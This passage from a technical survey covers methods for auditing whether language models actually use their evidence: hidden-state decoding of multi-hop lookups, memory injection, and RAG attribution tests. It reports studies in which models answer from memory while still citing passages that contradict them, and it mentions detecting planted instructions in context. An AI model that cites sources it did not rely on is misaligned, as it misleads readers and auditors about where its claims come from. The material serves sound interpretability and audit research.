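| Passages and notes | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 |
| Notes only | 54.9 | 75.7 | 68.1 |
| Passages only | 55.2 | 77.6 | 78.4 |

Restricting the final model to the notes lowers its score by between 2.5 and 8.4 points. The notes contain conclusions from earlier steps instead of source text, so this drop does not exactly measure the effect of selecting evidence. The notes make the computed keys visible, but they also carry over any earlier mistake, which the final model can't check without the passages.

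The copied sentences are easy to verify, since 95–99% of them appear word for word in the cited passage. But the model can still misread them. One question was whom a leader met while visiting the country that Steven Spielberg's grandparents came from. In one run, the model copied a genuine sentence about a meeting between Pope John Paul II and Mikhail Gorbachev, but took the pope to be the visitor and answered "Gorbachev". In 33.2% of development questions from MuSiQue, the model first failed at a step where it had the right passage but drew the wrong answer from it. In only 5.2% did it first fail at a step where the passage was missing.

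Gu also trained a small model to predict from the record of a run whether its answer was right. Removing information about the quotations, such as whether they were exact and contained the answer, did not significantly reduce the system's accuracy. An exact quotation shows that the evidence exists, but in this system it added little to the other signs of whether the model had reasoned correctly.

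*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) avoids this problem by answering questions with passages extracted from research papers, so the model can't add a false statement of its own. But the reader then has to combine the evidence. Systems that write new text tend to weaken the boundary between selecting evidence and writing the answer. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a design by Slobodkin and colleagues in which the model selects passages, groups them by planned sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. The model also receives the sentences it has already written, so evidence for an earlier sentence can influence a later one.

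Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first decides using the whole text and a selector then looks for evidence supporting that decision. A final check confirms that the model would make the same decision from the selected text alone. Accuracy doesn't drop, because the original decision stands. The check shows that the selected text is sufficient for the decision, but the model may have based the decision on something else.

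## Decoding intermediate lookups from hidden states

A selector leaves a list of sentences to inspect, but often there is no text to select from. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a language model needs to retrieve from its trained weights that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother's name was Lula. The first lookup should return "Stevie Wonder", which is the computed key for the second. An auditor would like to find that name inside the model, but no passage or memory slot holds it, so researchers try to translate the model's internal vectors into words.

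### From vectors to words

Every language model already contains one such translator, its output layer. This layer rescales the final vector and scores it against a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The *logit lens*, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 forum post, applies the same steps to a vector from an earlier layer.

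Suppose that vectors have two numbers and the vocabulary has three words: "Stevie" (1, 1), "Lula" (−1, 1) and "Michael" (1, −1). If we ignore the rescaling, a middle-layer vector of (1, 2) gives these words scores of 3, 1 and −1, so the lens gives "Stevie" a probability of 0.87. The lens always ranks some word first, even if the vector encodes nothing that a word could express.

Earlier layers may also encode information differently from the last one, so later methods train a translator for each layer. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, give a formula that covers both kinds:

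decoded probabilities = Softmax(W × norm(L h + b))

Here *h* is the internal vector, norm is the model's own rescaling, and W holds the stored vectors for the vocabulary. A trained lens learns the matrix L and the vector *b*. The logit lens leaves *h* as it is.

Training a lens needs no labels, because the target is the model's own final output. This is convenient but suits auditors badly, because a lens does better in training if it turns a vector about Stevie Wonder into the final answer, "Lula". Pettyjohn and colleagues cite other researchers' observation that trained lenses can "skip ahead" past intermediate results.

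*Patchscopes*, a third method, needs no training. Researchers copy the vector into a placeholder at the end of a different prompt, which describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung. If the model continues with a description of Stevie Wonder, they count the vector as encoding him. But the model processes the vector further before it generates any text, and that processing might identify Wonder even if the vector didn't already encode him.

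### Two steps in one pass

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to test each step separately. They wrote 45,595 two-step prompts and gave them to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

For the first step, they decoded the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They then changed the song to "Thriller" and compared the two probabilities. At the best layer, the right song gave the higher probability in 71% of prompts for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% by chance.

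For the second step, they pushed the vector slightly in the direction that raises this probability fastest and checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The output moved closer in 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Both tests succeeded together in at most 46% of prompts in the smallest model, compared with 25% by chance.

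The intermediate name was therefore easier to decode in larger models, but its effect on the answer was no more consistent. The averages also cover large differences between types of question. When prompts asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, each test succeeded on more than 80% of them in all three models.

The second test comes closer to measuring reliance, because it changes the vector and measures the effect on the output. But it records only the direction of the change, so a negligible improvement counts as much as a decisive one. Yang and colleagues say that the route they tested may not be the main one that determines the answer.

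### The same name behind right and wrong answers

If decoding a name showed that the model had used it, the name should be much harder to decode when the model answers incorrectly. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) compared correct and incorrect answers to prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate name is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a prompt if the model still answered correctly with part of it removed, as in "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since it might then be guessing from a famous name or a familiar pairing.

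They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately. The middle columns show how often Patchscopes decoded the intermediate name from the hidden state at the last word of the description, which is "Imagine" in this example.

| Model | Name found, right answers (%) | Name found, wrong answers (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
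| LLaMA 2 7B | 56 | 41 | 41 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49 | 48 | 32 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46 | 46 | 39 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75 | 78 | 66 |
| Pythia 12B | 73 | 61 | 63 |

In three of the six models, the intermediate name was about as easy to decode when the model answered incorrectly as when it answered correctly. An auditor who decoded "John Lennon" from one of these models would learn almost nothing about whether it then retrieved his wife's name.

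Biran and colleagues suspect that the first lookup sometimes finishes too late. If the model stores facts about Lennon's family in its early layers, it can't retrieve them when his name appears only in a later layer. To test this, they recorded a vector at a later layer, ran the prompt again, and put the vector into an earlier layer at the same position. This *back-patching* gives the model another chance to use the name to retrieve those facts. The last column of the table shows how many wrong answers it corrected.

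The repairs are weaker evidence than they appear, because an answer counts as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produces it, and a model with 32 layers has 496 combinations. Some of these edits might succeed by chance, and back-patching vectors from unrelated prompts would help show how often. The direct evidence that the name appears later when the answer is wrong is mixed. The name first appeared three layers later for wrong answers in LLaMA 3 8B, and later by smaller margins in three other models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

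### Answers that appear before the steps

Even so, in two-step questions the intermediate name usually appears at an earlier layer than the answer, which makes the readings look like a record of the reasoning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order breaks down in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name in two-step questions first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at layer 10.1. In four-step questions, the first intermediate name appeared at layer 5.6 and the final answer at layer 4.2. They warn that Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and can contain a relevant name by accident, but the reversal remained after they filtered the output.

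They suggest that the model can recall a likely answer directly from the wording of the question, alongside any step-by-step lookup. To test whether this early recall mattered, they replaced individual vectors with ones from a run where they had added noise to the question's subject. In GPT-J, an older model, early vectors at the last few tokens affected the answer more than vectors at the subject did. In Llama 3 8B, they affected it much less than vectors at the subject did, even though the answer could be decoded early.

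The order in which intermediate names appear across layers seems to depend on how a model learned the task. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented facts, such as who is whose instructor, and tested them on combinations absent from the training data. With enough training examples, the models answered four-step questions perfectly, and the intermediate names appeared in order from shallow to deep layers. Yao and colleagues note that finding a name in a hidden state doesn't show whether the model relies on it, so they added activation patching.

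### Adding the missing fact

Researchers can insert the intermediate fact as well as look for it. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, first applied the output layer to individual attention heads in GPT-2. With a prompt about which continent Russia is on, the words decoded from one head included "Moscow" and "Russian". When "the largest country in the world" replaced "Russia" in the prompt, the same head yielded commas and words such as "the" and "and". Sakarvadia concluded that the model often fails to retrieve what a description refers to, even if it has stored that information.

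The output layer may incorrectly decode a head in the middle of the model, so Sakarvadia also developed Attention Lens, which trains a separate translator for each head. Pettyjohn and colleagues calculate that a full set of these translators for GPT-2 Small has about 5.6 billion parameters, roughly 45 times as many as the model itself.

The repair, called *memory injection*, runs the logit lens in reverse. It adds up the stored output vectors for the tokens of the missing fact, multiplies the sum by a strength τ, and adds the result to the output of an attention layer:

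new attention output = old attention output + τ × (sum of token vectors)

The table shows examples from GPT-2 Small, with a strength of 4.

| Prompt | Added fact | Answer | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The God of Thunder is the son of | Thor | Odin | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| The first president to be assassinated succeeded in abolishing | Abraham Lincoln | slavery | 30.5 | 63.1 |
| The founder of Microsoft was born in the city of | Bill Gates | Seattle | 1.6 | 2.4 |
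| The highest peak in the world is located in the | Mount Everest | Himalayan | 3.4 | 22.6 |

On 106 handwritten prompts, the answer's probability increased by an average of 45% for GPT-2 Small and 68% for GPT-2 Large. On 1,000 prompts generated from the 2WikiMultiHop dataset, the average increases were 424% for Small and 204% for Large. These figures exclude outliers and come from the best of many combinations of layer and strength, 180 in the smaller model. The 424% increase starts from an average probability of 0.086%, and an increase of that size would bring it to only about 0.45%.

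As a control, Sakarvadia injected common words unrelated to the prompt. These lowered the answer's probability by 4–10% on average on the handwritten prompts, and never raised it by more than 18% on the generated ones. The content of the injection matters, but injecting "Bill Gates" could make "Seattle" more probable because the two often occur together, without the model looking up a birthplace. The control doesn't rule this out, because the common words have no such association with the answer.

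### Choosing a layer with a lens

Pettyjohn and colleagues returned to memory injection in August 2026 with a lens that needs far fewer computing resources. Their translator initially returns its input unchanged and learns only a limited correction, which cuts its parameters by 98.4% in LLaMA-3.3-70B. Training also compares the lens's output with the model's on only part of the vocabulary at a time. This let them place 482 lenses in the 70-billion-parameter model to read attention layers, feed-forward layers and the vectors that pass between them. They also studied GPT-2 Small and LLaMA-3-8B. They ran only eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, enough to show that the method runs at that size.

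For their injection, which differs from Sakarvadia's, they run one prompt that names the intermediate person and one that only describes that person, subtract the second prompt's internal vector from the first's, and add a multiple of the difference to the model at a chosen layer. On the 2WikiMultiHop prompts, the best injections raised the answer's average probability from 1.3% to 8.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 2.9% to 14.6% in the 70-billion-parameter one.

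The researchers use the lens to choose the layer for injection. They decode both vectors at every layer and pick the layer where the probability of the correct answer differs most between the two vectors. The table shows how much of the greatest possible improvement this choice achieved, compared with always using the last layer. Layers are numbered from 0, so the last ones are 31 and 79.

| Model | Strength | Best layer | Lens's choice | Improvement with lens (%) | Improvement at last layer (%) |
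|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 2 | 19 | 19 | 100 | 82 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 4 | 17 | 19 | 61 | 34 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 2 | 78 | 78 | 100 | 95 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 4 | 77 | 78 | 82 | 66 |

The choice of layer was stable in the smaller LLaMA model, where three separately trained copies of the lens selected layer 18 or 19. It was less successful on handwritten prompts in the 70-billion-parameter model, where the lens selected the last layer but layer 55 was best. The logit lens selected the last layer in every row of the table.

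A more basic limitation for an auditor is that a good choice of layer doesn't show that the lens has located the first lookup. The lens tests for the answer, not the intermediate person. The difference between the two vectors also contains everything that naming the person changed, which in late layers can include the finished answer. At a strength of 1, injecting this difference at the last layer replaces the vector from the description with the one from the name, so the model gives the answer it would have given to the prompt that names the person.

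GPT-2 Small gave the right answers to the 2WikiMultiHop prompts an average probability of 0.074% when the prompts described the person and 0.062% when they named the person. Because naming the person didn't help, Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that there is no helpful memory vector to inject in this case. The model probably didn't know most of the facts the prompts asked for about these people.

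This casts doubt on the 424% increase, which came from the same model and dataset. Sakarvadia's figures show the same pattern, with 0.086% for descriptions and 0.07% for names. If putting the name in the prompt doesn't help, the increase from injecting it is unlikely to come from restoring a missing step. An association between the injected words and the answer would better explain the increase.

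Pettyjohn and colleagues call lenses observational, and their experiments on toxic language show why. In LLaMA-3-8B, the least toxic vocabulary seen through the lenses appeared in the outputs of the feed-forward layers, but editing those outputs reduced toxicity the most. The inputs to the same layers looked highly toxic, but editing them made the model's text worse. Across six kinds of location, the correlation between visible toxicity and the benefit of editing was −0.43. Six points are too few to establish a negative relationship, but the examples show that the most readable location can be the wrong one to edit.

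### From a decoded word to a claim about use

A key can stay decodable after its use, as it did in the hybrid models, so decoding "Stevie Wonder" doesn't show that later layers will use the name in a lookup. Successful injection shows what the model can do with an added fact, but doesn't show what it did without it. Blocking attention to the word "Superstition" would test whether the model needs something from that position, but it would remove everything else stored there along with the name.

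A better test would replace only the name. While the model processes the prompt about the singer's mother, a researcher could remove the part of the vector that encodes Stevie Wonder and add an equally strong part for Michael Jackson. If later layers look up the mother of whoever the vector encodes, the probability of "Katherine" (Jackson's mother) should rise and that of "Lula" (Wonder's mother) should fall. A rise in the probability of "Michael" alone would not be evidence of a lookup, because the edit may have changed the output without triggering one, as in Wang and Reid's Newton example.

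The researcher should then make the same edit in a prompt that asks for the singer's birthplace. The answer should move toward Gary, Indiana, where Jackson was born, and not toward "Katherine". If "Gary" and "Katherine" both rise in both prompts, the edit is only strengthening words associated with Jackson. The experiments with Bill Gates and Seattle lack this control. Substituting a third singer would show whether any disturbance of the same size has a similar effect.

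If the answer changes to match the substituted name in both prompts, the auditor can conclude that the model relied on the name at that layer. If it doesn't, the model may still have used the name at an earlier layer or kept a second copy at another position, so the auditor has to repeat the edit across layers and positions. Neither result identifies the training documents that linked the singer to the song.

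## Retrieval-augmented generation: cited passages and remembered answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies evidence as passages that anyone can read, whereas researchers have to decode an intermediate name from a model's internal vectors. A separate program fetches the passages and can log every one, and the model cites them in its answer. This looks almost as easy to audit as the credit program with its eleven rows of invoices.

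Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system divides Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. A *retriever* turns the question into a vector and finds the passages whose vectors match it best. A *generator*, a language model with 400 million parameters, then writes the answer. They chose this design partly because, they argued, people could inspect the knowledge it accesses and revise it directly, which is hard to do with knowledge in a model's weights.

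### Two sources for one answer

The log covers what the retriever fetched, but the generator also has parametric knowledge. In one version of the original system, the generator reads one passage *z* at a time, and the system then combines the results:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ_z p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

The sum runs over the best matches, usually five or ten. The answer's probability therefore splits exactly into one term per passage, but these terms can misstate how much each passage contributed. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Germany?" The retriever gives a weight of 0.7 to a passage that states the answer and 0.3 to one about Berlin's nightlife, and the generator answers "Berlin" with a probability of 0.95 from either. The terms are 0.665 and 0.285, so the nightlife passage is credited with 30% of the answer's probability, although the generator might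 have said "Berlin" without any passage.

Lewis and colleagues saw something similar in a version that reweights the passages for each token. As the system wrote a quiz clue naming two novels by Ernest Hemingway, it put most of the weight for "Sun" on a passage that mentions *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first token of each title, the weight was spread more evenly across the passages. The generator also completed the title without retrieved passages when given only "The Sun".

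When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly. Some of these answers may have come from clues in the passages, so the figure doesn't measure memory alone.

Many later systems put all the passages into one prompt, which removes even the split by passage. The model's internals aren't cleanly divided either. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) argues against sorting attention heads into "memory heads" and "context heads", because the two kinds of knowledge are superimposed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that heads can switch between these roles when the conflict between passage and memory changes slightly. An auditor therefore can't switch off a fixed set of heads and assume that the model's answer then comes only from the passages.

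A strict instruction can keep a model from answering when the passages don't help. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was told to answer only from the supplied context. It declined to answer in all 147 attempts when the passages were true but off-topic. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly, about six points more than with the passages the retriever normally found. But the experiment doesn't show where the model's answers come from when a passage does help.

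### Replacing a date in the passages

Abbas and colleagues measured how often models answer from memory while citing passages. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on up to 800 questions each, with five Wikipedia passages per question:

1. The model answers the question and cites passages.
2. Software looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
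3. It replaces the number with a false one throughout the passages.
4. The model answers again. If it gives the false number, it followed the passages. If it gives the original one, the answer counts as coming from memory.

In one case, the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which shows that the false year came from the passages. In another case, the passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of those passages.

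Abbas and colleagues excluded the 19% to 24% of second answers that contained neither number. The table shows the results for the rest. The last two columns give the share of claims that had a citation.

| Model | From memory | Rate (%) | Memory claims cited (%) | Passage claims cited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
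| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Larger Qwen models generally answered from memory more often, perhaps because they had stored more facts. Model type mattered at least as much, since the Llama model's rate was almost twice that of the similar-sized Qwen model. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so the presence of a citation barely helps a reader tell where a claim came from.

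The citation figures need some care, because the test tracks only the number. One question was who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*. The edited passages gave the year 1952, but the model wrote that Jerry Reed played the part in the 1977 film, and cited three passages. The test counts the year as a cited claim from memory, but the model may have taken Reed's name, which is the answer to the question, from those passages and cited them for it.

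The rates also rise as the false number gets further from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the year moved by 2–5 years, 8.2% at the usual 18–40 years, and 16.3% at 120–200 years. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 8.5% to 17.6%. Rejecting an implausible date may be reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, and consider the smallest change the closest to a test of where an answer came from. The Seljuk example is a poor test by this standard, because the software moved the date by 829 years.

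When the prompt included four worked examples of cited answers instead of none, the share of claims Qwen2.5-7B made from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%. The number of retrieved passages had no clear effect.

Other tests define the failure differently, and their rates range from about one citation in seven to 57%. The lower figure comes from Khan and Bhuyan's *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), and the higher one from the harshest version of a planted-passage test by Wallat and colleagues.

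### Dates left in the titles

Abbas and colleagues first obtained much higher rates because of a mistake in their test. Their software edited each passage's text but not its title. A passage could be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read it in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

They found the mistake when people labelled a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. The two sets of labels differed in 18 of 97 cases, and 15 of those differences were due to the titles. Among the cases that the software had assigned to memory, the true number was still visible in a title or the question in 31–95%, depending on the set of results.

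Editing the titles and excluding numbers that appear in the question lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On another set of questions, whose answers are lists, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. Before the correction, all the rates were between 12% and 22%, which the researchers at first took for a stable finding across datasets.

The title repeated the evidence, and an auditor could easily make the same mistake. To test whether an assistant relied on a refund policy, the auditor would have to change the deadline in the page's text, headings and file name, and on any other page that repeats it.

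### Answers that objected to the edit

Qwen2.5-14B often gave a third kind of answer. When the edited passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it gave that date with two citations, then added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error in the information provided. The researchers counted 140 answers, a quarter of this model's total, that repeated the false number, also gave the true one and objected to the source. The other five models produced six such answers between them.

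Abbas and colleagues count these answers as following the passages. With these answers excluded, the model's rate of answering from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. People checked the automatic labels on 116 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, and their majority view differed from the label on 20. In 18 of those cases they thought the answer came from memory, and in 15 of the 18 the model had followed the passage while objecting to it. Such an answer depends on both the passage and the model's memory, so a label with only two values can't describe it.

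The objections could also be a problem for the test, because a model that recognises tampering may behave differently than it would with genuine documents. Smaller edits reduce the problem but don't remove it, since Qwen2.5-14B still objected 43 times when the edit moved the year by at most five. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the substitution test needs only a model's written answers, so researchers could also run it on the largest commercial models.

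### How deletion tests work

Editing every passage and generating a new answer takes a lot of work, so developers want a score they can calculate for any answer. Most existing methods are deletion tests. The simplest, leave-one-out, removes one passage or sentence at a time.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to need fewer runs. It keeps or removes each sentence at random, with equal chances, and calculates the probability of the original answer from what is left. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a simple formula to the results:

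log-odds of the answer ≈ b + Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero. This is reasonable because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

In one example, a model is asked which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011, and it answers Steven Wilson. The method found both facts needed for the answer, giving its highest score, 7.96, to text about his 2011 album and its next highest, 5.17, to text that lists King Crimson among the artists he has worked with. It also ranked planted instructions as the most influential text in more than 95% of tests.

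### Why duplicates defeat them

A planted instruction is easy to find because it usually has no duplicate and the model doesn't already know it. Retrieved passages, however, often repeat each other. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.9 if at least one copy of a fact remains and 0.1 if none does. The difference in log-odds is 4.4. A single copy gets credit for all of it, and the table shows how much each copy gets when there are more. These figures follow from the methods' definitions and ignore the further shrinkage that LASSO causes.

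| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Leave-one-out fails as soon as there are two copies of a source, because removing one always leaves the other. ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both, but with five copies, a given copy matters only when the other four are removed, which happens in one run in sixteen. The *Shapley value* adds the sources one by one in every possible order and averages how much each changes the result, so five copies share the 4.4 equally. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) recommends the Shapley value for this reason.

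Duplicates are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) found that for 102 of 196 questions about long illustrated documents, two or more of the question's 15 candidate passages supported the same fact. In tests that included GPT-6.1, answers could survive the removal of the page labelled as evidence when a copy of the fact remained elsewhere. *CUE-R* (2026) likewise reports that removing both supporting passages did far more damage than removing either one alone.

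A fact the model has already learned acts like an extra copy that can't be deleted, so all the scores in the table fall to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They suggest holding back a few random deletions to check whether the formula predicts their effects, which would reveal many cases of duplication. The check would not detect a fact the model has already learned, because the formula would correctly predict that deletion changes nothing.

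The ContextCite paper also mentions a failure that resembles the indirect contributions in a memory network. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", ContextCite may find no source for the second sentence, because the first already supplies the year. The age still depends on the source for the year of birth.

### Detectors compared

Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the same claims, using the results of the substitution test as labels. The table shows a selection.

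| Signal | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing all passages, at the disputed number | 0.78 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Effect of removing all passages, over the whole sentence | 0.60 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.54 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Support check with an entailment model | 0.53 | 0.45–0.55 |
| ContextCite | 0.51 | not tested |

ContextCite did no better than chance on the one model it was tested on. It was designed to rank sources, not to decide whether the answer came from any of them. But the result fits the calculation above. When several passages give the same date, removing one has little effect on the model's answer, whether the model took the date from the passages or remembered it.

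The support check tests whether a passage entails the claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that it must fail because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is right for unedited passages, which support both claims from memory and claims from the passages, but it doesn't explain the scores in this experiment, where the passages contradicted every claim from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed number for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims that followed the passages. A simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the entailment model gave the claims from memory a higher average score, 0.33 compared with 0.21. It evidently failed to detect a wrong year when the passage was on the right subject, so the method is weak at checking support as well as at tracing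 a claim's origin.

The best signal compares the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages. The claim probably came from memory if the model gives "1977" just as high a probability without the passages, and probably came from the passages if that probability is low. This signal had an average AUROC of 0.79 over the six models. Averaging over the whole sentence weakens it because most of the words have nothing to do with the date.

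In real use, a detector wouldn't be given the number to examine. When the researchers scored every number in an answer and took the most suspicious, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67. Measuring the model's confidence with the passages present was useless, because that confidence is high whether the model remembered the number or read it.

### Knowing a fact and using it

The comparison with and without passages has a more basic limitation, because it measures whether the model already knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number without passages for 220 of the claims. For 191 of these, it followed the edited passages and gave the false number, and it answered from memory for only 29.

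A detector that flagged every claim the model already knew would therefore catch 29 of the 35 claims that came from memory, but 87% of its flags would be wrong. Within this group of 220 known claims, the signal's AUROC was only 0.65. This group matters most to an auditor because a model can't easily produce a claim from memory unless it already knows it.

Abbas and colleagues also worked out whether acting on the flags would help. If missing a claim from memory costs *c* times as much as a false alarm, flagging is worthwhile only if the share of flags that are right exceeds

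1 / (1 + c)

If a missed claim and a false alarm count equally, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the best share for any model was 45%. If a missed claim counts three times as much, more than a quarter is enough. This weighting may be more realistic, because a false alarm only makes a reader check a sound citation. With it, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 7% or less for the other models.

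In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that tests with contradictory passages show how a model resolves a conflict, but not which source it uses when there is none. They built examples in which the model could get the answer from only one source. If the model could name a person or place without the passage, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to rely on memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to rely on the passage. Probes trained on the model's internal vectors distinguished the two cases with F1 scores of up to 0.96, compared with about 0.65–0.68 for classifiers given only the text.

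These examples leave out the case where post-rationalisation happens, when the fact is in both the passage and the weights. The probe learned to separate prompts that contain the name from prompts that don't, so it might classify the answer as read from the Berlin passage simply because "Berlin" is in the prompt. Brink and colleagues also report good results on prompts where the passage contradicts information in the weights, which suggests that the probe detects more than the name's presence. A better test would be to run the probe on the 220 claims already in Qwen2.5-7B's weights, with their passages unedited, and compare its verdicts with the substitution results. Abbas and colleagues did not try methods that use internal vectors.

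### Citing and answering in parallel

If a model takes an answer from a passage, the same part of its calculation might also produce the citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching to see what makes Llama-3.1-8B add a citation. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document in the prompt stating that Kampala is the capital and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. After the answer, the model either opened a citation with a square bracket or ended the sentence with a full stop.

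They then copied internal vectors between the runs and measured how far the preference for the bracket moved:

score = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

A score of 1 means the copied vector fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means it had no effect. No single part of the model was enough to restore the preference fully, and the most helpful attention heads typically scored 0.1–0.3. Preventing a citation was much easier. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference.

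Much of the citation process seems to depend on a name that appears in both the document and the question. After an early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, the vector for "Uganda" in the question indicates that the document mentions it. Copying this vector from one run to the other could restore or prevent the citation, even though the question's wording was the same in both. The vector at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model can cite by a rule of thumb that runs in parallel with answering.

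Their attempts to adjust the process support this. When they multiplied the outputs of the relevant parts by 1.2, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had left out and answered almost as many questions correctly as before. A developer could apparently make a model cite more without making it rely more on its documents.

The case for two parallel processes is incomplete. The study covers one model and mainly prompts with a single document, and van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also describe late layers gathering signals at the answer's position. The relevant document, unlike the irrelevant one, both mentioned Uganda and stated the answer. A document saying that Uganda borders Kenya would separate the effect of the name from that of the answer. If the model cited it for "Kampala", the matching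 name would be enough to trigger a citation.

### Checking support

Because an answer's origin is so hard to establish, a developer might settle for checking that the cited passages support it. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, show that even this check requires care. They tested how well eight automatic scorers distinguish generated sentences that people judged to be supported by the evidence from those judged unsupported. The table shows the AUROC of three scorers: a general entailment model, BERTScore (which measures similarity in meaning) and MiniCheck (a model built to check facts against documents).

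| Dataset | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| LFQA | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA, which has short claims, but was close to guessing on LFQA, which has long answers. LFQA's much longer evidence passages may be part of the reason. Long answers alone don't explain the drop, because HAGRID has them too and the same model did best there. No scorer was close to the best on every dataset. When the scorer with the best average on three datasets was used on a fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 lower than that of the best scorer for that dataset.

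A large language model used as a judge avoided the worst failures, scoring 0.73–0.92 on the first four datasets, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. Two such models agreed with each other much more than with people, so their agreement can't replace human labels. Ding and colleagues recommend testing a scorer on human labels from the dataset where it will be used. Even a perfect scorer would test only whether the cited passage supports the answer, not whether the model relied on that passage to produce it.

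### When a supporting citation is enough

A supporting passage is enough when the question is whether a particular claim is true and someone reads the passage. Much of science and journalism works like this, since people often find the best reference for something after they have learned it.

Brink and colleagues open with the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer about a refund rule that didn't exist. They use it to argue for tracing where answers come from, but checking the chatbot's claim against the airline's official policy would have been enough to catch the mistake.

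When the retrieved passages conflict, the reader also needs the retriever's log, because the model may have cited only the passages that match its memory.

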